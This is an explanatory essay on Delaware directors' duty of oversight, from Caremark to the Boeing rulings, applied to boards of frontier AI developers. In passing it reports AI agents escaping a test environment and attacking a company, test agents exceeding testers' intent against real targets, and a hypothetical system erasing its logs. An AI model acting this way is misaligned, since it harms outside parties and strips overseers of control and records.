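# Board Oversight Duties and Director Liability for Catastrophic AI Risk

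## Boards, directors and the hazards of frontier AI

Company law gives directors final authority over a company and makes them answerable for how they use that authority, including for the dangers the company creates. Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The dangers they create include catastrophic AI risk, which is the chance that an AI system causes or enables mass death, very large damage or a lasting loss of human control.

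Most American law on directors comes from Delaware, where a great many US companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated. The law firm Faegre Drinker advises in its guide *So, You Are a Corporate Director, Now What?* (2022, updated June 2026) that a director who meets Delaware's standards will probably avoid liability in most other states too, because many of them look to Delaware for precedent.

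### What a board does and who sits on it

Under § 141 of the Delaware Code, *Board of directors*, the board either manages a company's "business and affairs" or directs the people who do. In practice it nearly always directs. *The Delaware Way*, an explainer on the State of Delaware's website, lists long-term plans and the hiring and firing of executive officers among the board's decisions. Shareholders elect the directors and can usually vote them out. The board acts by majority vote, so a single worried director can ask questions and argue but cannot give orders.

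Officers, such as the chief executive and the chief financial officer, run the company from day to day. An officer can also be a director, and chief executives commonly are. Most other directors are outsiders who work elsewhere or are retired, mainly because the board has to judge the officers, who are poor judges of themselves. US stock exchanges therefore require most listed companies to fill a majority of board seats with independent directors, who don't work for the company or have any other significant tie to it.

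Outside directors have limited time for board work. Boards of S&P 500 companies met 7.1 times a year on average, down from 8.1 a decade earlier, according to the *2025 U.S. Board Index* (2025) from Spencer Stuart, a firm that recruits directors. *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom* (Sikora, 2025), written for an American directors' association, reports that independent directors now give their board more than 300 hours a year, or about six hours a week, up from under 250 hours a year a decade ago. It adds that the hours cannot rise much further before people start to doubt the director's independence. OpenAI and Anthropic both grew to enormous size while they were private, and directors of private companies generally spend less time on board work. In a Spencer Stuart survey (2024), they reported 148 hours a year, against 242 for directors of public companies.

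Few of these outsiders are engineers. Spencer Stuart's *2026 S&P 500 New Director Snapshot* (2026), the latest annual count, reports that S&P 500 boards appointed 364 new independent directors, of whom 37% were chief executives and 54% had retired. Their average age was 60.1. A year earlier, only 16% of new directors came from technology or telecommunications, a category that could include a former telephone executive. *2025 U.S. Board Index* (Anderson, Thornton and Daum, 2025) cites a survey in which 63% of directors, but only 43% of chief executives, thought their board's expertise matched the company's most pressing issues. These figures describe large American companies in general, and the board of an AI developer may look different, but they do show the kind of person for whom the legal standard for directors is designed.

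Outside directors work part-time and learn about the company mainly from the managers they supervise, who propose the agenda, write the papers and give the presentations. Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees or carefully chosen experts, although the courts expect directors to read those reports critically.

Directors' dependence on others for information is more awkward at a frontier developer than at a supermarket chain. A director can learn about a supermarket by walking through a shop, but visiting an AI company won't tell her whether a new model could help someone grow a dangerous virus. The staff who know may work for the managers who want to release it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by dividing the work. A named manager owns each risk,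 the board oversees senior managers' decisions about it, and an independent audit function, protected from colleagues' pressure, can challenge those decisions.

### Care, loyalty and the business judgment rule

The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves of the important facts before they decide, and to take expert advice where they need it. Delaware judges generally find a breach only where directors were grossly negligent, meaning they fell drastically short of what a careful person in their position would do. In the best-known example, from 1985, the Delaware Supreme Court found that the directors of TransUnion had accepted a buyout at $55 a share without enough inquiry or advice. Lumen Learning's *Liability of Directors and Officers* recounts that the court held them liable for $23.5 million.

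The duty of loyalty requires a director to act in good faith for the company's benefit. She may not enrich herself at the company's expense or have it break the law for profit. Knowingly disregarding her duties is bad faith, which counts as disloyalty even if she gains nothing. Delaware courts treat the duty of oversight as part of the duty of loyalty. Directors must try in good faith to set up a system that reports serious risks to the board, and then heed what it reports.

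Under the business judgment rule, judges start from a presumption in the directors' favor and will not second-guess an honest, informed decision by directors without a conflict of interest, even if it turns out badly. A plaintiff can overcome the presumption by showing gross negligence, bad faith or a conflict affecting most of the board. The reasoning behind the rule is that shareholders want directors to take risks, and directors who feared a lawsuit over every failure would take too few. This reasoning works well enough when shareholders bear the loss, but it is weaker when a bad decision could kill people who are not shareholders. Even so, if a board hears the test results, takes advice and votes in good faith to release a model, and the release breaks no law, the rule applies as it would to any other business decision.

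### How a shareholder sues for the company

Suppose that a developer's board approves the release of a model, criminals use the model to shut down a chain of hospitals, and the developer loses $100 million in damages and lost contracts. Because the loss is the developer's, any claim against the directors whose failure led to it belongs to the developer. The board normally decides whether the company sues, so the directors would have to decide whether to sue themselves. H2O's *Derivative Litigation* (2025), a chapter of an open law casebook, illustrates the problem with theft, which would be much more common among directors if only the board could punish it.

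Courts therefore let a shareholder bring the company's claim when the board cannot be trusted with it. This is called a derivative suit because the shareholder's right to sue derives from the company's. Under an older Delaware ruling, *Harden v. Eastern States*, whatever the shareholder wins belongs to the company. If she owns 1% of the developer and recovers the whole $100 million, the company receives the full sum, her stake gains about $1 million in value, and the hospitals and their patients get nothing from her suit.

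Shareholders can bring some claims for themselves rather than on the company's behalf. In *Tooley v. Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette, Inc.* (2004), the Supreme Court of Delaware held that whether a claim is direct or derivative depends only on who suffered the harm, the company or the individual shareholder, and who would benefit from a remedy. A shareholder could sue for herself if the directors had cheated her of her vote, but not if her shares fell because the company lost $100 million, since the company suffered that harm and she felt it only through her shares.

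Even after showing a loss, the shareholder must overcome the business judgment rule and often an exculpation clause as well. Delaware lets a company put such a clause in its charter, freeing directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty or bad faith. With the clause in place, the directors in the hospital case would owe no damages even for gross negligence. Faegre Drinker notes that officers get less protection, because the clause cannot shield them from a claim brought on the company's behalf. A grossly negligent chief executive could therefore owe damages in a suit where equally negligent directors would not.

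### What could go wrong at a frontier developer

Help with biological weapons is the hazard with the highest possible death toll and the least clear evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped several scientists from using its models for research that could have aided such weapons, but the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate, as Volz reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. In a 2025 trial, 153 novices did not do significantly better on eight weeks of laboratory tasks with AI models than with the internet alone. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the trial's transcripts in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026) and found that the models had often given wrong advice, including several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. Directors therefore have less reason to be reassured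 by the trial than they did when it was published.

The evidence is more direct for large cyberattacks. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, AI carried out or orchestrated most of the hacking operations described, while humans picked the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Suspected Russian spies, for instance, used AI agents to rebuild their malware whenever security products detected it. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they are weak evidence of how common such attacks are. In tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK government's simulated network attacks, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. It finished a 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts and an attack on an industrial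 control system in three of ten.

Loss of control means that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, do things nobody asked for and people may be unable to stop. In July 2026, OpenAI's experimental agents left their test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. The same month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had problems with agents in its own tests, which consisted of 122 runs of simulated hacking challenges across seven models. In 10 runs, Mobile Europe reported, agents went beyond what the testers intended, and some of the activity was aimed at real people and organizations. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. They cut the agents off within about an hour of noticing unusual data transfers and found no resulting real-world harm, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.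 AISI still called the behavior "possible, sustained, and new".

Boards therefore receive a mixture of test scores, near misses and misuse that the company happened to catch. Directors have to use this evidence to judge how likely something far worse is, and what probability would be too high. US regulators have set such a limit for aircraft, requiring that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours. When Campos and colleagues surveyed AI developers in early 2025, none had explicitly set a comparable limit.

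### Three questions about who pays

When people ask whether "the company" or "the people in charge" are liable after an AI disaster, they are asking at least three questions, which can have different answers.

| Question | Who brings the case | Who pays | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the company liable to its victims? | The people and organizations it harmed | The company | The victims |
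| Are the directors liable to the company? | The company, or a shareholder on its behalf | The directors or their insurers | The company |
| Can a regulator punish either? | A public authority | The company or, where the statute allows, individuals | Usually the state |

In the hospital example, the hospitals and patients would sue the developer under the ordinary law of negligence or defective products, and would not have to prove anything about the board. They generally could not collect from the directors personally, because a director is not liable for the company's wrongs just by holding the post, though she may be if she took part in them. The shareholder's derivative suit comes afterwards and concerns only how the directors treated the company. It could fail because the directors were honest and informed, even if the victims recover all their damages. A regulator can act only if someone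 broke a rule. It might fine the developer for failing to report a danger even if the danger never hurt anyone, and some statutes also allow penalties against individuals, such as a ban on serving as a director.

S&P 500 directors earned an average of $336,352 in the 2025 index, so a ten-member board earns about $3.4 million a year, roughly 3% of the loss in the example. Directors rarely bear even that much alone. *AI Comes to the Board Room in a Black Box* (Irvin, Tucker and colleagues) describes the usual protections for their personal assets, which are a promise by the company to cover their costs and an insurance policy that backs it. Directors' own money could not fund compensation for a catastrophe, so their liability can only do good beforehand, by changing what they ask for, read and refuse to approve.

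Delaware's judges shaped the duty of oversight in cases about contaminated ice cream and illegal health care payments. In both, the company's business was familiar, the law already defined the wrongdoing, and inspectors or prosecutors knew what to look for. A board deciding whether to release a new AI model may lack all three. Can a duty developed in such cases constrain decisions about frontier AI?

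## The Delaware duty of oversight

The state where a company is incorporated sets its directors' duties, wherever the company has its offices. Delaware law governs the boards of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Delaware's duty of oversight therefore covers most but not all of the leading American developers, and a company can avoid it by reincorporating in another state if its shareholders agree.

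No statute contains the duty. Delaware's judges built it up case by case in shareholders' suits, most of which the shareholders lost.

### From Allis-Chalmers to Caremark

Delaware case law on director oversight starts with the state Supreme Court's decision in *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers Mfg. Co.* (1963). Allis-Chalmers made electrical equipment and had more than 31,000 employees at 24 plants. From 1956, some employees conspired with competitors to fix prices and rig bids, and the company pleaded guilty to federal antitrust charges. Shareholders sued the directors but could not show that any of them had known. They argued instead that the directors should have had a system for catching such conduct, particularly since the company had accepted two federal orders against price-fixing in 1937. The court rejected this argument. Only three of the directors had ever heard of the 1937 orders, and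 those three had satisfied themselves that the company had done nothing wrong. The court held that directors could trust their subordinates, and had no duty to run "a corporate system of espionage", until something made them suspicious.

Thirty-three years later, Allen (1996) read that ruling much more narrowly in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*. William Allen headed Delaware's Court of Chancery, the trial court for company disputes. Caremark, a health care company, had paid doctors through consulting agreements and research grants, and prosecutors charged that some of the payments were illegal rewards for sending it patients. The company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in all. Shareholders sued the directors and the two sides settled, so Allen only had to decide whether the settlement was fair. His opinion is the best known on oversight,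 although the case never went to trial and he thought the directors would very probably have won. They had lawyers' advice that the contracts were legal, an internal audit plan and an ethics hotline. The directors paid nothing in the settlement, and the company promised modest changes, including a compliance committee that would meet at least four times a year.

Allen explained why directors could no longer wait for suspicion to arise. He reasoned that they have to supervise the company and cannot do so without timely information. Federal sentencing guidelines had also raised the penalties for corporate crime and offered reductions to companies with programs for detecting it, and any rational board would take this into account. He concluded that directors must try in good faith to make sure that the company has an information and reporting system they judge adequate. The level of detail was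 a matter of business judgment, and no system would catch everything.

Allen then set a very high bar for liability. Shareholders had to show that the directors lacked good faith, and only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would show that. They also had to show that the failure caused the loss, and Allen thought it obvious that even an adequate system would not prevent every loss. Causation could be a serious obstacle after an AI disaster, because the directors might argue that no report could have warned them of a capability that the company's researchers had missed. Allen called the shareholders' claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win, and judges have quoted the phrase ever since.

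### The two branches and the need for bad faith

In *Stone v. Ritter*, Holland (2006), writing for the Delaware Supreme Court, approved Allen's standard and gave it the wording judges still use. Under the reporting branch, directors breach the duty if they "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls". Under the second branch, they breach it if they set up such a system and then "consciously failed to monitor or oversee its operations", so that they could not learn of risks that needed their attention. This is called the red-flag branch because it also covers directors who receive a clear warning and deliberately do nothing. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics, stresses that the branches are separate, so a board with a good reporting system can still fail by ignoring what it learns.

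A bad result does not prove either failure. In *Stone*, staff at the bank AmSouth had failed to report suspicious activity connected with a Ponzi scheme, and the bank paid $50 million in fines and penalties. A federal regulator found that its anti-money-laundering program lacked adequate board oversight. The directors still won, and Holland wrote that the shareholders were trying to "equate a bad outcome with bad faith". The bank had an anti-money-laundering officer who briefed the board every year, a compliance department of nineteen people and a board committee that reviewed the program every quarter. The shareholders admitted that no red flag had reached the board.

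Holland also placed oversight under the duty of loyalty, whereas Allen had described it mostly as a matter of care. Holland reasoned that a director who knowingly neglects her duties cannot believe in good faith that she is serving the company. The change matters in practice because an exculpation clause would make a duty of careful oversight almost worthless in a suit for damages but cannot excuse disloyalty. However, shareholders also face a heavier burden of proof, because they must show not just gross negligence but that the directors knew they were failing in their duty.

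Directors seldom put bad faith in writing, so a judge has to infer it from what the board did and did not do. To take over the company's claim, a shareholder must set out specific facts that give reason to think the board cannot judge the matter fairly, usually because too many directors face a real prospect of liability. She has to do this before she can question anyone under oath. Her main tool is § 220 of the Delaware General Corporation Law, which lets shareholders inspect company records. In March 2025 the legislature narrowed it mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. Those documents tend to present the board favorably, but if years of minutes never mention a danger, the shareholder can argue that the board never discussed it.

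Automated monitoring may make bad faith even harder to prove. Many companies now use AI systems to screen transactions and complaints for signs of wrongdoing. Matera argues in *Algorithmic Oversight* that a board cannot consciously ignore a warning that the software never produced. He adds that evidence of a broken monitor, such as whistleblowers' complaints that don't match its output, can be a red flag. The argument applies equally to a developer that uses one AI model to watch another.

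### Blue Bell and mission-critical risk

Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company, made ice cream and very little else. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Leo Strine, then Delaware's chief justice, took the company's history from a shareholder's complaint, which the court had to accept as true at that stage (Strine, 2019).

From 2009 onward, inspectors kept finding problems at Blue Bell's three plants, including condensation dripping into empty cartons and a spider near the ingredients. Tests for listeria, a bacterium that can kill, came back positive five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014. Managers received these results, but the board's minutes record no report of them. The 2014 minutes mention sanitation only once, in September, when the vice president of operations told the directors that a recent outside audit had gone well.

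On February 13, 2015, Blue Bell learned that Texas health officials had found listeria in its products. The board met six days later but did not discuss it. The company began a limited recall on February 23. The directors first discussed the problem two days later and left the response to management. By late March, health authorities suspected a link between the ice cream and infections in Kansas. The board passed a resolution supporting the chief executive. Blue Bell recalled all its products on April 20. Eight people had fallen ill, and three of them died. Blue Bell shut all its plants, laid off more than a third of its workers and ran so short of cash that it sold an investor the right to buy 42% of the company.

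The Court of Chancery dismissed the shareholder's suit. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, an outside laboratory tested for contamination, regulators inspected the plants, and managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The trial judge thought the shareholder's real complaint was that the monitoring system had worked badly, which is not a breach of the duty of oversight.

Strine and his four colleagues reversed the decision because, on the facts alleged, Blue Bell had no board-level system for monitoring food safety. No committee dealt with food safety, the board set aside no regular time for it, and no protocol required managers to report on it to the directors. Blue Bell's compliance with federal rules showed only that managers were following them, at least nominally. General briefings on operations did not count either. Strine wrote that "Caremark would be a chimera" if they were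 enough, since managers discuss operations at practically every board meeting of every company.

Strine described food safety at Blue Bell as "essential and mission critical", a term still in use. Before *Marchand*, directors could hope to defeat a claim under the reporting branch by pointing to compliance work almost anywhere in the company. Now the board itself needs some way to hear about the risk on which the business depends. The directors still choose the method, and Strine said expressly that the court was not examining how effective a system had been. The law firm WilmerHale wrote in *Another Reminder From Delaware About the Duty of Oversight* (2019) that the ruling did not alter the duty. The wording of the duty did stay the same, but the court became much stricter about what counts as having a system. The parties later settled, so the allegations against Blue Bell's directors were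 never proved.

It is less clear which other risks are mission-critical. Blue Bell was an easy case because the company had one product and operated in a heavily regulated industry. In *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), the law firm Jones Day expected plaintiffs' lawyers to use the ruling in other cases, especially after serious safety failures. Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics finds no clear standard in the decisions. It suggests that courts may treat a legal risk as mission-critical if it is central to one key operation of a diversified company. They might even do so for a risk that no binding law covers, if the company relies on the component involved to an extraordinary degree and industry guidance recommends action.

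*The Ungovernable Machine*, an essay from Stanford Law School, applies the test to AI systems that modify themselves with little human review. It argues that the safety of such a system would be central even to a company with ten product lines, if all ten ran on it, but acknowledges that no court has yet held this. A frontier developer resembles Blue Bell more than most technology companies do, because so much of its business depends on a few models. The main difference is that Blue Bell was subject to extensive food safety law. Delaware judges have been much less willing to find a breach where no law governs the danger, as when they dismissed a suit over the hacking of the software company SolarWinds.

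### Warnings that reached the board

Less than four months after *Marchand*, Slights (2019) applied it to the red-flag branch in *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation*. Joseph Slights was the trial judge in the Blue Bell suit, and the Supreme Court had just overturned his dismissal of it. Clovis was a drug company with nothing on the market and one especially promising treatment for lung cancer. The rules of its clinical trial allowed it to count a tumor as having shrunk only if a later scan confirmed the result. According to the complaint, management told investors that about 60% of patients had responded, while papers given to the board showed that such figures included unconfirmed responses. One presentation carried the label "Unconfirmed". The confirmed rate was as low as 28–34%, and the shares immediately lost 70% of their value when it came out.

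Slights allowed the claim to proceed. According to the law firm Snell & Wilmer, he reasoned that a red flag has to be visible to a careful observer, and that a careful observer monitors the company's mission-critical regulatory issues. Clovis's directors were unusually well qualified to understand the slides. Several had run biotechnology companies, and one was a Harvard medical professor who had led clinical trials. Directors of an AI developer may see safety scores that depend just as heavily on what the company chose to count, and few will have comparable training.

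*Teamsters v. Chou* (2020) concerned AmerisourceBergen, a large drug distributor with a subsidiary that illegally repackaged cancer drugs. According to Stanford Law School, the board ignored years of warnings, including a Justice Department subpoena, and the company paid $885 million in penalties. The court allowed this claim too, although the subsidiary was only one part of the business, so a risk can evidently be mission-critical even at a company with more than one product. In 2021 another judge allowed claims under both branches over Boeing's 737 MAX crashes.

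### Officers

Officers usually hear about a danger before directors do. In January 2023 the Court of Chancery held, in a suit over McDonald's, that officers also owe a duty of oversight. Shareholders alleged that the company's head of human resources had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had harassed employees himself. The judge declined to dismiss the claim, the CLS Blue Sky Blog reported. Officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information about their own areas and report red flags upward. Like directors, they breach the duty only through bad faith. Weeks later the judge dismissed the shareholders' claims against the directors, which left the board, not the shareholders, to decide whether to sue the officer.

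Matera notes that lawyers still debate this extension of the duty. If it survives, it could matter more at a frontier developer than the directors' own duty. Stanford Law School says it would cover the chief technology officer and the chief AI officer. One red flag it describes is an internal report that a self-modifying system has begun erasing its logs. A head of safety who deliberately kept an alarming test result from the board would be an even more obvious defendant.

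### The dispute over the doctrine

Roy Shapira, a law professor, welcomes the recent cases. In *A New Caremark Era* (2021), he argues that oversight suits have become a real threat, and he attributes much of this change to shareholders' inspection of company records. A detailed complaint makes public what the directors knew and when. Directors care about their reputations, so the prospect of exposure can influence them even if insurers would pay any damages. Other boards can also learn from the complaint what they should have been asking.

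After leaving the bench, Strine defended the doctrine again in *Caremark and ESG, Perfect Together* (2021), written with Kirby Smith and Reilly Steel. They argue that a company that aims to do more than the legal minimum for its workers, customers and surroundings is less likely to break the law. In their view, a board can handle safety and legal compliance through one process and should not treat safety as a separate, optional cause.

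Boards cannot rely on paperwork alone to protect them from liability. *Marchand* may encourage them to create a committee, put safety on the quarterly agenda and keep excellent minutes while nothing changes in the factory, because the court refused to examine how well an oversight system works. But in a 2020 case about the vehicle maker Kandi Technologies, as Stanford Law School describes it, the judge looked beyond the existence of an audit committee to its failure to act on years of auditors' warnings. A new committee can therefore protect directors under the reporting branch but expose them under the red-flag branch if they fail to act on the serious reports it receives.

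Stephen Bainbridge, a law professor at UCLA, thinks the courts erred in *Caremark* and should at least not extend it beyond compliance with the law. He argues that managing risk is inseparable from taking it, so a judge who reviews how a board managed a risk is reviewing a business decision. Monitoring takes money and attention, and a board has to decide how much to do. A judge who first examines the company after people have died will be tempted to think it should have done more. Allen shared much of this worry. He warned in *Caremark* itself against second-guessing by "ill-equipped judges or juries", and he defended risk-taking on the ground that investors can spread their money over many companies. He added that shareholders who want better judgment can elect different directors.

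Critics still complain that judges have gone too far. Yehonatan Shiman made this argument in *How Caremark Has Become Oversized*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in September 2026. His example is an $8 billion suit against Meta's directors and officers. In July 2025 it became perhaps the first oversight claim involving a public company's director to reach trial, and the parties settled on the second day.

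Strine writes in *Marchand* that judges ask only whether the board tried. He lists suits that failed despite terrible results, including one over General Motors, where customers had died, and one over Citigroup, which had lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages. His argument is a strong reply to the fear that any disaster will make directors liable. It is less convincing on whether judges can easily tell a board that tried badly from one that did not try, because he and Slights disagreed about that when reading the same Blue Bell minutes.

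Allen's point about investors is weaker for frontier AI than it was for health care contracts. Diversification protects an investor from the collapse of one developer, but not from an engineered pandemic, which would damage every company in her portfolio and could kill her.

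## When a warning obliges the board to act: the two Boeing cases

Two suits over Boeing aircraft are the best guide to how Delaware judges distinguish a board that made no attempt at oversight from one that tried and failed. In September 2021, Judge Morgan Zurn let shareholders sue Boeing's directors over two crashes that had killed 346 people. On August 13, 2026, she dismissed a suit over a panel that blew out of a Boeing jet in mid-air. Between the rulings, Boeing had rebuilt its board's oversight of safety, partly as a condition of settling the first suit.

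### The crashes and the missing committee

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both crashes involved faults in the design of the aircraft's software. The shareholders got past the motion to dismiss in 2021 because no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and the directors received no regular reports on it, according to *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), a comparison of the two cases by the law firm Debevoise. Aircraft safety was as central to Boeing as food safety was to Blue Bell, so these gaps were enough for a claim under the reporting branch.

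Zurn also let the shareholders argue that the Lion Air crash was a red flag and that the board had ignored what it implied about the aircraft, which stayed in service until the second crash. She dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). In their *Motion for Clarification*, Boeing's director defendants stressed that she had ruled on a partial record. The parties settled that November, so no court tested the allegations on a full record.

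When the shareholders' lawyer, Joel Friedlander, asked Zurn to approve the settlement, he acknowledged weaknesses in his case. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court* (2022), he says it would have been very hard to prove that the directors' bad faith before the Lion Air crash had put a defective aircraft into production. He thought he had a stronger claim about the months between the crashes, when the directors could have grounded the fleet. But grounding it then would still have cost Boeing a great deal, so he could not have blamed the delay for all of the $20 billion or more that the company lost. Friedlander had a motive to play down the claim, since he was defending the sum he had accepted for it. Still, his reasoning is sound and would apply to an AI developer. The missing committee allowed the shareholders to proceed with their suit, but they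 expected to win, if at all, because of what the directors did after a specific warning.

The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million (FOX 13 Seattle, *Judge approves $237.5M Boeing settlement with investors over 737 Max*), about 1% of the loss. As in any derivative suit, none of the money went to the victims.

Boeing also agreed to change how its board worked, and Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, lists the main reforms:

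- an Aerospace Safety Committee made up of independent directors
- a safety organization inside the company that reports to this committee and to the chief engineer
- at least three directors with knowledge of aviation, engineering or product safety
- different people as chief executive and chair of the board

*The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a page by Lieff Cabraser, one of the firms that brought the suit, also mentions a five-year ombudsperson program for employees with safety concerns.

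### A well-informed board and four missing bolts

Boeing used these arrangements regularly. The board met at least every two months and discussed aircraft safety at every meeting. The Aerospace Safety Committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and its members had extensive experience in fields such as engineering, manufacturing and aviation. They reviewed a register of safety risks, reports on incidents in service, concerns raised by staff and figures on repairs to faulty work. Managers were supposed to tell the directors about any significant incident within 24 hours, or as soon as they reasonably could. The audit committee received a report every year on the company's main legal risks.

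On January 5, 2024, an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX climbing out of Portland, Oregon, lost a door plug, the panel that fills an unused doorway, at 15,000 feet. Seven passengers and a crew member suffered minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely. Investigators traced the blowout to work in Boeing's factory. The fuselage had arrived from a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, with defective rivets. To reach the rivets, workers removed the four bolts that held the plug in place and never put them back. Nobody on the job that day had experience with door plugs. The workers closed the plug without an inspection and did not record removing anything.

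The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded 171 aircraft and capped production of the 737 MAX at 38 a month. Its audit listed 97 alleged rule violations by Boeing and Spirit. Three public pension funds from Ohio and Oklahoma then sued 25 current and former directors and officers of Boeing.

Before the ruling, Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in 'Repeat Offender' Suit* (2026) described the theory behind such a suit, that a company should face stiffer liability if it fails, reforms and fails again. Zurn applied the usual standard. The funds could hardly claim that Boeing had no reporting system, since an earlier group of shareholders had negotiated the existing one. They relied instead on the information directors had received through it. Their complaint discussed three years of reports and presentations over 95 pages and treated nearly every update about manufacturing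 risk as a red flag.

### What makes a warning a red flag

Drawing on earlier Delaware decisions, Zurn set out what shareholders have to show:

- The warning reached the directors. In the courts' usual phrase, somebody waved it in front of them.
- It showed that the company was breaking the law or was otherwise heading for "corporate trauma", meaning serious harm to the company.
- The need to act was so clear that ignoring the warning implies a conscious disregard of duty.
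- The misconduct it pointed to was similar to what later caused the harm.

A warning has to meet every one of these conditions, and each of those in the 95 pages failed on at least one.

Many of the warnings were too general to oblige the board to act. The directors knew that the company had hired an inexperienced workforce after the pandemic, that parts arrived with defects, and that delays forced employees to do some jobs out of sequence. Zurn classed these as business risks that any large manufacturer has to manage. She added that regular updates about them may simply be evidence that the reporting system works.

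Other warnings had no clear connection to the accident. Managers told the directors about debris left inside aircraft, poor control of tools, unapproved parts and alleged retaliation against employees who acted as safety inspectors. Any of these can make flying more dangerous, but the funds did not allege that any of them contributed to the blowout.

The FAA's letters are the most troubling of the warnings that Zurn rejected. FAA rules require Boeing to keep records when workers remove parts, and a missing removal record was part of what went wrong with the door plug. The directors learned from the annual compliance reports for 2022 and 2023 that the FAA had sent letters of investigation and notices of formal action. According to Boeing's later plea agreement, the FAA had acted many times since 2019 over the company's policy on removals. The funds inferred that the directors had known about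 these actions. Zurn rejected that inference because nothing in the complaint showed that the directors knew what the letters were about.

So a vague summary protected the directors better than a precise one would have. They could have asked what the letters concerned, but failing to ask was at worst careless unless they were deliberately avoiding the answer.

### Yellow flags and the false stamps

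Zurn called the warnings she rejected "yellow flags" at best. The term comes from an earlier suit against directors of the bank Capital One, in which the judge called the reports yellow flags of caution. In the Boeing ruling, the term covers general operational risks and specific problems that managers are already working on. A director who sees a yellow flag should keep watching, but leaving the problem with management is not bad faith.

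The hardest warning to classify concerned false inspection stamps. Boeing employees stamp a record to certify that they have completed a required step in building an aircraft. Some were stamping steps they had not completed properly, and the directors knew it. Through the first half of 2022, managers told the Aerospace Safety Committee about stamping allegations, which they rated a moderate risk, and about two plans to correct the problem. The compliance report for that year described new training, simpler instructions and an analysis of the causes. A year later, managers reported that the level of false stamping had been steady since 2021 and that their efforts had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". They attributed much of it to employees misunderstanding the process and had added more training.

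This warning had reached the directors, and it concerned a failure to follow required procedures. It also somewhat resembled the accident, in which workers skipped an inspection and did not make a record. It still did not support the claim, because Zurn saw no need for the board to step in. Management was "extremely attentive to the issue", she wrote, and the directors were hearing about a risk that managers were addressing step by step. Delaware judges have held in other cases that an attempt to fix a problem is generally not bad faith just because it fails. Zurn did not say how many years a problem can go unchanged before the board has to act.

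The funds also argued that the board had set production targets that Boeing could not meet safely or legally. They compared Boeing with Massey, a coal company accused of deliberately flouting mine safety laws for profit. Zurn rejected the comparison because the targets broke no law and managers had moved them when problems arose. In April 2022, managers planned to build 38 aircraft a month by the end of the year, but by December they had postponed this to mid-2023. A board that sets an ambitious release date for an AI model would have the same protection, and proof that the company had sometimes missed such dates for safety reasons would strengthen it.

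Zurn let the board decide whether Boeing should sue its officers, because most of the directors faced no serious prospect of liability. In 2024, a federal court in Virginia refused to dismiss claims that Boeing had misled investors about its safety oversight. Zurn gave that ruling little weight because the claims concern how Boeing described its oversight rather than the oversight itself.

### Does this reward paperwork?

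After this ruling, directors can receive every warning about a problem, watch managers work on it for years, and still owe nothing when it causes a disaster. As long as the managers have a plan, whether it works has little effect on the directors' liability.

Zurn answered that the funds' theory risked turning the depth of Boeing's reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". If every candid report could later count against the directors who read it, directors would have good reason to ask for fewer reports, and managers to write blander ones. She also quoted the line "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is" from the directors' brief.

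That is a convincing answer to a complaint that treated nearly everything as a red flag, but it is less convincing about the stamps. A judge could hold that one specific breach, which managers had admitted was not improving, called for a board decision without holding that the other warnings did too. The funds may have hurt their case by burying their best evidence in 95 pages.

Yim, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, contrast *Boeing* with a 2025 decision about Regions Bank that was harder on directors. Kathaleen McCormick, the head of the Court of Chancery, held that several warnings could together amount to a red flag even if none did so alone. She also accepted a disgruntled former executive's complaint as a red flag, although judges had usually treated such complaints as mere accusations. The bank's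 directors had not ignored the problem, but they had taken a year and a half to end an illegal practice while they worked out how to replace its revenue. McCormick thought this delay could show bad faith.

The two rulings are only just compatible. Boeing's managers tried to stop the false stamping and failed, while the directors of Regions Bank, on the facts alleged, chose to let an illegal practice continue because it was profitable. A board can therefore be slow to fix a problem because its remedies don't work, but not because breaking the law is profitable. Yim and colleagues still read the tone of *Boeing* as a return to the days when judges dismissed almost every oversight claim. They note that the facts favored the directors, since the board had spent years on reform and the accident caused only minor injuries. A judge might find it harder to write the same opinion after hundreds of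 deaths, although none of Zurn's conditions depends on how many people are hurt.

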